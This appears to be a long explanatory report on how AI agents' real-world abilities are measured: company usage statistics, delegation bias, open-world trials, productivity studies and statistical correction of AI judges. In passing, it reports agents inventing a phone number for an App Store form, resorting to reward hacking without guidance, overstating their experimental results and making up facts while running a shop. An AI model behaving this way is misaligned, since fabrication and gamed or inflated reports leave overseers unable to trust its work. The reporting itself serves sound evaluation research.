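The most detailed example is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), which covers the coding agents its research staff use. Among delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that runs models and serves them to users.

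OpenAI had described its method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI agent classified each task's outcome, and OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated the method for the November report, so some details may have changed.

Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose 60% of sessions have a clear outcome and agents succeed in 46% of those. The true rate across all sessions could be anywhere from 28%, if every uncertain session failed, to 68%, if every one succeeded. The exclusion probably also removes much of the open-ended work, because a session that ends with passing tests has a clear outcome, while one that ends with a research plan may not.

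Counting only unaided successes also lowers the success rate substantially. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so the overall success rate for tasks of that length was more than twice the unaided rate. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, since users also interrupt an agent to add a preference or because they have changed their minds.

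Estimates of human time are another source of error. In METR's comparison, described earlier, about one in five of its estimates were off by more than a factor of four, and OpenAI's groups of tasks each span only a factor of two. Some tasks in the two-to-four-hour group must therefore take 45 minutes or ten hours. If short tasks are more common than long ones, more of the misplaced tasks will be short, which makes agents look better on long tasks than they are.

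The table gives these results as time horizons, which are easier to compare with METR's. They come from fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups for each month, as if every task in a group had the group's middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
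| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is only slightly slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and just outside its interval. The 80% horizon hardly changed. A fit to two points is crude, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the table. Still, the same data can show fast or slow progress depending on the success rate used.

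### Better agents or better delegation?

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. A firm could see its success rate rise this way without any improvement in its agents. Suppose agents always succeed on 80% of monitoring tasks and 30% of coding tasks. In March, staff delegate the two in equal numbers, and in October, monitoring makes up 80% of what they delegate:

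| | Success rate | Share in March | Share in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Coding | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| **Average success** | | **55%** | **70%** |

The average rises by 15 points although the agents are no better at either task. Evaluators can remove the effect by applying March's shares to October's success rates, which gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%, the same as in March. Equivalently, they can count each monitoring session in October as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a session and each coding session as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 sessions. This makes the estimate less precise, because coding sessions are only 20% of the total but carry half of the weight. By a standard approximation, 1,000 reweighted sessions give an estimate about as precise as 640 unweighted ones would.

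The September report gives some evidence of such a shift at OpenAI. Agents' work on monitoring runs, the kind of task they later did best, grew notably between January and August. The report measured this work by the amount of text the agents generated, so the number of tasks could have grown by more or less. It also says that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate.

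A shift between these kinds of work is unlikely to explain the whole doubling. Even if staff had delegated only the serving code in March, with its rate of 25%, monitoring would have had to grow from none of the tasks to 39% of them to bring the average to 46%. This calculation is rough because the two rates cover tasks of all lengths.

Reweighting can't correct for changes in which tasks people choose within a category. Researchers learn which bugs an agent can fix and stop giving it the others, so success at "debugging" rises even if debugging keeps the same share of sessions. A better test would give October's agents a random sample of March's tasks, saved with their files and software. It would also need a new way to grade the results, because the users who judged the original attempts have moved on to other work.

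METR had the opposite selection problem in a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. METR therefore believes the true speed-up was larger than in the raw data. Many developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

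METR then explored transcripts of coding sessions as another way to estimate how much time agents save. The basic calculation divides the time a person would have needed alone by the time the person spent with the agent. If a developer spends two hours directing agents through ten hours' worth of work, that work gets done five times as fast. But if the developer works the other six hours of the day at the usual speed, the day produces 16 hours' worth of work in eight, which is only a twofold gain. Even that estimate is too high if some of the delegated work was worth doing only because the agent made it quick. Transcripts also contain only the work that people chose to give to agents, some of which was missing from METR's trial.

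### Different companies count different things

Google DeepMind's figures for its Gemini 4 Argon model sound far less impressive than OpenAI's. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at the company still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Anthropic published a third measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

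These percentages have different denominators. Suppose a company's staff have 100 equally long coding tasks in a month. They delegate 50 to agents, which finish 23 alone and lead another 15 under supervision. A measure like OpenAI's would give 46%, because agents finished 23 of the 50 delegated tasks unaided. A measure like Anthropic's would give 38%, because agents led 38 of all 100 tasks. A measure like Google's would give 77%, because 77 of all 100 tasks still needed a human. So the three companies' percentages don't show whether they are at similar or very different stages of automation.

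### Letting users vote

Arenas collect users' preferences between two results instead of estimating whether each result succeeded. In Code Arena, from the company LMArena, a user describes a web application, two unnamed models each build it using tools, and the user tries both versions and votes. Code Arena turns the votes into ratings in much the same way that GDPval-AA turns its comparisons into ratings. Users keep submitting new requests, so there is no fixed answer key that could leak.

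However, the requests are not a random sample of work. A visitor to a public website is more likely to ask for a simple game than to upload a client's accounts. Voters also judge what they can see in a few minutes, so they might prefer an attractive shop page even if it loses every tenth order. Longer tasks make this worse, because few people would wait for two agents to write an investment memo and then check both memos against the folder.

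Developers can also choose which models they enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena's chatbot ranking before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of ten points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. A developer who published only that rating would appear to have improved the model just by testing many variants.

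### Kinds of work that haven't turned up yet

No sample of sessions includes every kind of task. The Good-Turing estimate, which statisticians developed from wartime codebreaking, shows how much a sample is missing:

**share of future use in unseen kinds ≈ n₁ / n**

Here *n* is the number of sessions and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If 90 of 300 sampled sessions are the only ones of their kind, about 30% of future sessions will belong to kinds not in the sample.

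Of the 300 sessions in the sample, 90 are the only one of their kind. If we removed a session at random and treated it as new, there would be a 90 in 300 chance that the other 299 included none of the same kind. A session that is actually new therefore has about a 30% chance of being unlike anything in the sample.

Adding more sessions would help only slowly. Good and Toulmin's related formula predicts how many new kinds a second sample of equal size would reveal. It takes the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. With 90 kinds seen once, 30 seen twice and 12 seen three times, another 300 sessions would reveal roughly 70 new kinds.

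Rare work matters most when evaluators turn a usage log into a fixed benchmark, because they would naturally build tasks for the kinds of work that keep appearing. If agents succeed in 70% of the 210 sessions of recurring kinds and 40% of the 90 one-off sessions, their average over all 300 is 61%. That is a fair estimate of their success rate in future use, including on kinds of work not yet seen, provided people's habits stay the same. A benchmark built only from the recurring kinds would give an estimate of 70%.

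The estimate also depends on how finely evaluators divide the work. OpenAI's September report uses a scheme from Epoch AI with six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Any large sample will include all six, so the formula would give an unseen share of zero. But each phase covers very different tasks, so researchers can change what they delegate within a phase without anyone noticing. Narrow categories reveal such changes but contain too few sessions to measure success in each.

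### Twelve minutes or 27 hours?

Naam uses the new company data to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, into METR-style horizons. When he matches the models, the converted horizon at an 80% success rate is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. He also projects a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes from the simple fit above, and about nine minutes at Google.

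The larger ratios are about four times as high as a like-for-like comparison would give, because they measure one company's ordinary use against the best model from any company. The remaining gap is still large, and Naam finds that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted.

He attributes the gap mainly to the messiness of real work, which benchmark makers tend to avoid because they need tasks that a program can score. METR has observed that results on its own costlier tasks come closer to OpenAI's figures. This supports Naam's explanation if the tasks that are cheap to build and grade are also unusually tidy. Newsroom America gives a likely reason why agents do worse on tasks that call for judgement. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and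 this training is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete. A researcher might ask for a result that the data can't support, or abandon the project halfway through. Benchmark makers try to remove impossible tasks, but usage logs include them. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, agents must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, this alone would cut the 80% horizon to a tenth of its length, but would reduce the 50% horizon by less than half. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the main criticisms of his argument. Evaluators could test this explanation by having people attempt a sample of the same requests, since people would fail the impossible ones too.

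Human hours may also mean different things in the two sets of data. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, while a company's estimate may assume an employee who knows the code. In METR's first time-horizon study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve a few of METR's own software issues. A task that OpenAI counts as one hour could therefore count as five hours or more on METR's scale.

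The internal figures also use a stricter standard, because the agent has to satisfy a researcher without any help, while a benchmark may require only that the code passes its tests. As for the benchmarks, Naam's figures are conversions from another index rather than measurements, and METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it had at the time.

Impossible tasks and unfamiliar contractors could together account for a gap of 33-fold or more, even if messiness had no effect on how well agents perform. But nobody has measured either effect in OpenAI's data, so messiness could still explain most of the gap. The cause may not matter much to a manager deciding what to delegate, because in the internal figures agents often failed when skilled staff handed them real work. It matters a great deal for forecasts, because better agents may well learn to cope with messy requests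 but still can't complete impossible ones.

### Private records and company control

Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because the records contain so much private information. Even with names removed from the investment memo's folder, someone who knows the company's revenue and largest customer could still identify it. Changing those details would protect the company, but the accounts, forecast and contracts would all have to be changed consistently, which is much of the work of writing a new task.

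Companies can publish aggregate statistics instead. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without private details, groups similar summaries and hides groups that include too few people. On artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. OpenAI's September graph of success rates leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These minimums protect individuals, but they also remove rare tasks, which agents may handle worst.

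The companies also decide what to release. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

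OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI. Naam praises OpenAI's openness and criticises Anthropic for withholding data while predicting that AI will soon double its pace of progress. Publication would be more useful if the companies agreed on definitions, because each can now choose the measure that suits it.

### Work that nobody delegates

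An organisation can test agents on all the work it does regularly, rather than only on the tasks its staff happen to delegate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this with recurring tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch held the agents to the standards it expects of its own staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric points on average. The evaluation included tasks that Epoch's staff might never have trusted to an agent. However, it took more work than a standard benchmark, and the results may not apply to a law firm or a hospital.

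Usage logs provide almost no information about tasks that people rarely delegate to agents. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August, possibly because agents plan badly or because researchers like to do the planning themselves. The few planning tasks that researchers did delegate were probably the easy ones.

The gap in the logs is more serious for dangerous tasks. A sample of 300 sessions with no attempts at a serious cyberattack is consistent with a true rate of up to 1%, or 1,000 attempts in every 100,000 sessions. Even a complete log would reveal little about what a determined attacker could achieve, because safeguards stop many attempts early, attackers disguise their requests, and most users have no reason to test whether an agent could break into a power company. Evaluators have to set such tasks themselves to find out whether an agent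 can do them.

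## What can a few long real-world trials show?

Evaluators can also give an agent one hard real-world project, such as publishing an app or running a shop, and study closely what it does. A success shows that an agent can do the project, but a failure may show only that one attempt went wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues call these trials open-world evaluations and describe them with five criteria, none of which is decisive. The agent works among live users, services or platforms. The project would take a person days or weeks. The trial has only a few tasks, often just one. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. Finally, evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading its logs. The compiler project missed the first criterion because it ran in a sandbox, but it still counts.

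Kapoor and colleagues place these trials at the far end of a range of five kinds of test. The simplest tests, like the multiple-choice exam MMLU, consist of single questions. Next come open-ended chats, then agent benchmarks scored only on the outcome, like SWE-bench, and then agent benchmarks whose makers also read the logs, like METR's. Tests further along the range are closer to real work but harder to repeat. GDPval resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade it and an outcome-only benchmark when AI judges do.

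They argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate an agent's ability. Benchmarks overstate it because developers can train on similar tasks, and the evaluation platform Harbor is already also a training platform. Benchmarks understate it because an agent that meets a CAPTCHA or a usage limit fails the task, even if it could have done the rest well. Both errors can affect the same score, and the score doesn't show which is larger.

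### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX, a project to run such trials regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the code than in the steps required for publication, which include signing certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance questionnaires and a review by Apple. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness, with its own Mac and accounts for email, GitHub and Apple's developer site. The setup took about eight hours of human work and cost $50. Two dry runs, which stopped before submission, revealed bugs in the harness.

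The team told the agent that it was being evaluated and what help it could request. Agents may behave better when they know someone is watching, which would make a test of their conduct unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues consider this less of a problem in a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can publish one, even if it knew it was being tested.

The agent took 45 minutes to build an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later without objections, so the trial didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection. People intervened five times, but four of these were due to Apple's rules or a harness crash. The agent caused the fifth by failing to find login details that the team had already given it.

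Kapoor and colleagues count one other error. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one. The team didn't notice until they read the logs, so nobody intervened. The published app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store listing has a badly formatted screenshot.

The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to developing and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. That came to 2,880 checks over ten days at about 34 cents each, so checking once a day would have cost a few dollars. Partway through, without being told to, the agent cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by handing the checks to sub-agents and keeping shorter notes. A spammer who already had the setup could probably submit another app for about $30. The team therefore warned Apple four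 weeks before publishing its results.

### A compiler and a shop

The compiler project tested whether agents could sustain a much larger piece of work. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote one in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, or about $10 a session. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux for three types of processor.

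Kapoor and colleagues report that the new compiler passed 99% of a demanding test suite made for GCC, a standard compiler. But the programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Once the new compiler's code reached around 100,000 lines, bug fixes began to break features that had worked.

Experts disagreed about how good the compiler was. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed. Critics pointed to a bug report that the compiler failed on "hello world", usually the first program a beginner writes. Kapoor and colleagues think the two sides disagreed partly because the project never specified what it was measuring. The project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks towards a well-defined goal, but weaker evidence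 that they can produce software people should rely on. The agents could also check their progress against extensive tests, so in that respect the project is more like the login repair than the investment memo.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small automated store in Anthropic's office, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine business, an older Claude model had more than quadrupled its starting money on average. The two setups differ in many ways, but the results probably differ partly because real customers can talk an agent into a discount, while the simulated ones bought according to a formula.

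In a second phase, the agent ran on newer models and made a profit each week, although Wall Street Journal journalists still persuaded it to give its stock away. Andon Labs has since given another agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where the agent also hires the staff. A shop produces new results every week, so one trial can show whether an agent is improving, but only in that shop.

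Kapoor and colleagues survey ten trials in all. Four others show how much the costs and results vary:

| Trial | Cost | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (Cursor) | $10,000–50,000 | Displayed simple websites | Far from ready for users |
| Rewrite of the Next.js web framework (Cloudflare) | About $1,100 | Covered 94% of the original's functions | Relied on existing tests and tools |
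| Faster model training (Karpathy) | Under $100 | Cut training time by 11% in two days | Small absolute gains |
| Playing Pokémon (Anthropic) | Undisclosed | Made progress in the story | Got stuck in one place for about 80 hours |

### Research questions without a published answer

An agent that writes a compiler or a web framework may have seen similar code in training. The second CRUX trial, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by taking the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether researchers can measure and adjust a language model's personality as a set of traits. The other was how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model expects.

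Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had six days, computing time and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

Other developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but an acceptance is weak evidence of quality. NeurIPS twice had separate committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. Developers can also generate many papers and announce only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

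In the shadow evaluation, one paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments. They also said the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and wrote papers about negative findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

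Each agent could ask a sub-agent to review its draft. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper. They could easily have checked by having it review the two human papers too.

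The team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and it failed in much the same way. It used a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper.

The human grading has weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. They had spent months on research that the agents had to do in six days, and no human researcher tried to meet the same deadline. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would probably have produced longer papers with the same faults, since the agents left much of their budget unused. That is plausible, but we still don't know how well a person would have done in six days.

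In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI had two models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had misrepresented results in the final papers.

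Two newer models did better on Epoch's problem but still didn't fully solve it. Since they already knew about the human method, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better research ability. Shadow evaluations have the same weakness once the papers they use are published, and one of the two NeurIPS papers is already public. Evaluators therefore need new questions for each generation of models, so they can't be sure whether a better result comes from a better agent or an easier question.

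### What one result proves

One success in one run is consistent with any true success rate above 2.5%, and one failure with any rate below 97.5%, by the method used earlier for small samples. A single success still shows that the agent can do the task, whereas a failure doesn't rule that out because it may be due to a poor prompt, harness or budget.

A single success still shows very little about reliability. In one *ResearchGym* (2026) run, an agent beat the published solution to a research problem from a leading conference, but agents did not do this reliably. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on 36 long research tasks and found that performance varied substantially between runs. If two agents each attempt a project once and only one succeeds, the difference may be luck. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and say open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models.

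Two rejections alone would also be weak evidence, because an agent that wrote an acceptable paper 84% of the time would still fail twice in a row in about one in 40 pairs of attempts. The logs strengthen the evidence by showing that both agents abandoned good ideas after poor experiments and then failed to start again. The third run had similar problems with a different model and harness. Agents like these are therefore likely to repeat the fault, but newer models may not.

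But reading logs is slow. *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for reading them, reports that one shadow evaluation generated 13 million tokens, or pieces of text, 89% of them in work delegated to sub-agents. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analyzing its logs. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, that is more than $15,000, or five times the model budget for one paper. Readers can also interpret the same log differently. The co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or were too committed to their first conclusions.

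### Choice of task, human help and publicity

Evaluators who choose the task could pick one that will produce the result they expect. The core CRUX team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and the rejection of both papers fits that view. The team disclosed its view, recruited collaborators with other views, recorded their predictions in advance and released its reviews. It also wants people who disagree with it to help lead future trials. These steps make bias easier to spot, but two papers can't represent all AI research.

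Human help is another concern because it can supply the ability being tested. In one surveyed trial, Claude Code, guided by people, trained a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Without guidance, Claude Code and a second agent both resorted to reward hacking. Kapoor and colleagues defend helping agents with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, but want evaluators to record when, why and how they helped.

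It is not always clear whether an intervention fixes the test setup or helps with the task itself. In the research trial, the team fixed a bug in the harness, gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more readably. The extra day and the rewrite request helped with planning and writing, which are part of research. Both papers failed anyway, so the help doesn't weaken the conclusion. If they had passed, it would have been much harder to say that the agents had done the research by themselves.

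Publicity can also mislead, because companies have good reasons to announce successes with their own models and keep quiet about failures. When failures go unpublished, a real but rare success can look typical. Often the only account of a trial comes from the people who ran it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting costs and, where possible, success rates for a given budget, and releasing the logs so that outsiders can check them. But later agents can copy published logs and solutions, so the same trial may be easier if it is repeated a year later.

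### Timing people with and without AI

Productivity trials measure how much AI helps people rather than how far an agent gets by itself. For its best-known trial, in 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

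This design avoids much of the difficulty of grading open-ended work. The developers keep working until the result meets their project's standards, and evaluators only have to record the time. The recorded time includes writing prompts, checking output and fixing mistakes, which most benchmarks leave out. But it reflects the developer and the tool together, so a slow result doesn't show that the tool couldn't do the task alone.

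METR ran a second trial with newer tools and announced in February 2026 that it would change the design. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. METR didn't trust these estimates, mainly because of the withheld tasks described earlier. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

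Withholding tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI cuts half of them to 20 minutes but doesn't affect the rest. The average time falls by a third. If the developers withhold 40 of the 50 tasks that AI speeds up, the average for the remaining 60 falls by only 11%. Evaluators could prevent this by assigning the tasks themselves, but then they would have to find tasks that resemble the developers' own work.

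Even an accurate speed-up for one kind of work may not carry over to a whole project, as in the earlier example of the developer's eight-hour day. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)**

In the research trial, the agents handled the engineering but not the judgement. If engineering takes up 60% of a researcher's time and agents make it 100 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 2.5 times as fast.

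### Asking the staff

Staff surveys are much cheaper than either kind of trial and can cover work that no benchmark includes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools, and none thought it could. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so the average is a poor guide to the typical gain.

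The first METR trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up. Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague is more concrete, but they have to predict how it would perform in a job it has never done, and they may be biased because they work for the company that sells it.

The CRUX team's survey shows that such predictions can be far off. Before the research trial, 12 collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the agents' papers would earn at least a weak acceptance, and most expected, correctly, that the agents would take shortcuts. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved every technical problem except one bug in the harness.

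## How can scarce expert judgement be stretched across many tasks?

Evaluators need fewer expert grades if they use them to correct an AI judge instead of having experts grade everything. The method is statistically sound, but in tests on agents so far, each expert grade used this way has been worth only about 1.1 to 1.6 expert grades used alone, mainly because the judges make too many mistakes. Evaluators can also have experts grade only the results that most need their judgement, or choose tasks that reveal more about the agent.

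### Correcting the judge with a small sample

The basic design has two stages. An AI judge grades a large sample of an agent's results. Experts grade a small random sample, which the judge grades too, and the average difference between their grades and the judge's is an estimate of the judge's bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, add this correction to the judge's average:

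**estimate = (1/N) Σ judge + (1/n) Σ (expert − judge)**

The first average covers the *N* results that only the judge grades, and the second covers the *n* results that both grade. If the judge passes 60% of the large sample, and its pass rate on the small sample is eight percentage points higher than the experts', the estimate is 52%. The method works with any judge, however biased, as long as both samples are random draws from the same set of results. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

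The two averages are independent, so their variances add:

**variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(expert − judge)/n**

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, experts grade 200 results and the judge grades another 10,000. If the judge agrees with the experts 85% of the time and errs equally often in both directions, the difference between their grades is zero in 85% of cases and plus or minus one in the rest, so its variance is 0.15. The variance of the combined estimate of the success rate is 0.25/10,000 + 0.15/200, or 0.000775. Experts working alone would need 0.25/0.000775, or about 320 grades, to be as precise. With 95% agreement, the combined estimate would be as precise as one from about 900 expert grades alone.

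| Agreement with experts | 1,000 judge grades | 10,000 judge grades | 1,000,000 judge grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 167 | 196 | 200 |
| 85% | 250 | 323 | 333 |
| 95% | 500 | 909 | 999 |

The table shows how many expert grades the combination is worth. Adding a hundred times as many judge grades as expert grades is equivalent to adding ten expert grades at 85% agreement and almost 600 at 95%. At 75% agreement, the correction is slightly worse than ignoring the judge. A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving an unreliable judge less weight, and would make the 200 expert grades worth about 265.

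### Paying for the runs

Even if judge grades are cheap, each graded result requires a run of the agent. At $10 a run, producing 10,000 results costs $100,000. Having an expert grade 320 results at $150 each would cost about $51,000, including the runs, and be just as precise as the combination with 85% agreement.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of results that experts should grade to get the most precision for the money:

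**share = √( (c / C) × e / (V − e) )**

Here *c* is the cost of a result that only the judge grades, *C* the extra cost of an expert grade, *e* the judge's error rate and *V* the variance of the experts' grades. With *c* at $10, including the run, *C* at $150 and *V* at 0.25, the formula gives these shares:

| Agreement with experts | Share that experts should grade | Saving compared with experts grading everything |
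|---|---|---|
| 85% | 32% | 18% |
| 90% | 21% | 35% |
| 95% | 13% | 57% |

If agreement falls below about 77%, the experts should grade everything.

These figures assume that each expert grade takes an hour. In the investment memo example, an expert first needed ten hours to learn the folder, so 200 grades on 200 different tasks would take 2,200 hours. If five systems attempt the same 40 tasks, an expert can learn each folder once and grade all five memos. This also produces 200 grades, 40 per system, but takes only 600 hours.

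### The factor-of-two limit

A judge is least useful when it is weaker than the model it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model being tested, correcting its grades can at best halve the number of expert grades needed. They first show that no unbiased method can make an expert grade worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) grades, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. They then show that ρ² is at most one half whenever:

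**0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with experts ≤ model's true success rate**

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, and the judge correctly grades 90% of the good results and 90% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 results, 100 are bad. The judge rejects 90 of those, but also 90 of the 900 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. With this judge, 200 expert grades are worth at most about 330. If the agent succeeded only half the time, a tenth of the judge's rejections would be wrong, and the 200 grades could be worth about 560.

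The proof assumes that grades are pass or fail, that experts grade a uniformly random sample, and that the method uses no information about individual tasks. Applying the limit to new models also assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. A newly released model is often better than every model available to judge it, so the limit applies when evaluators most want help. It applies equally to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model.

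The theorem does not cover agents that fail most of their tasks, such as those in *Agents' Last Exam*, but the savings in expert grading can be small for them too. If an agent succeeds on 25% of tasks and the judge is right 85% of the time, 100 expert grades combined with the judge's grades are at most as informative as 170 expert grades alone.

In practice, the gain was often well below a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues calculated the maximum gain for several judges and models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the maximum exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the maximum, but it stayed below two when the tested model was stronger than the judge.

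### Judges with an easier job

The limit rises if the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, each expert grade can be worth up to 2/ε grades, so a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could raise the limit to eight. Evaluators can try to make the judge more accurate by giving it a reference answer, tools or more time.

The 2026 survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* contrasts judges that see only a fixed packet of material with judges that gather evidence and run checks before deciding. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the evidence-gathering judges agreed with experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for simple judges, and cut 86 hours of evaluation to two. If half the results were good and the errors were balanced, this improvement would mean that one expert grade could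 be worth at most 2.8 expert grades, up from 1.2.

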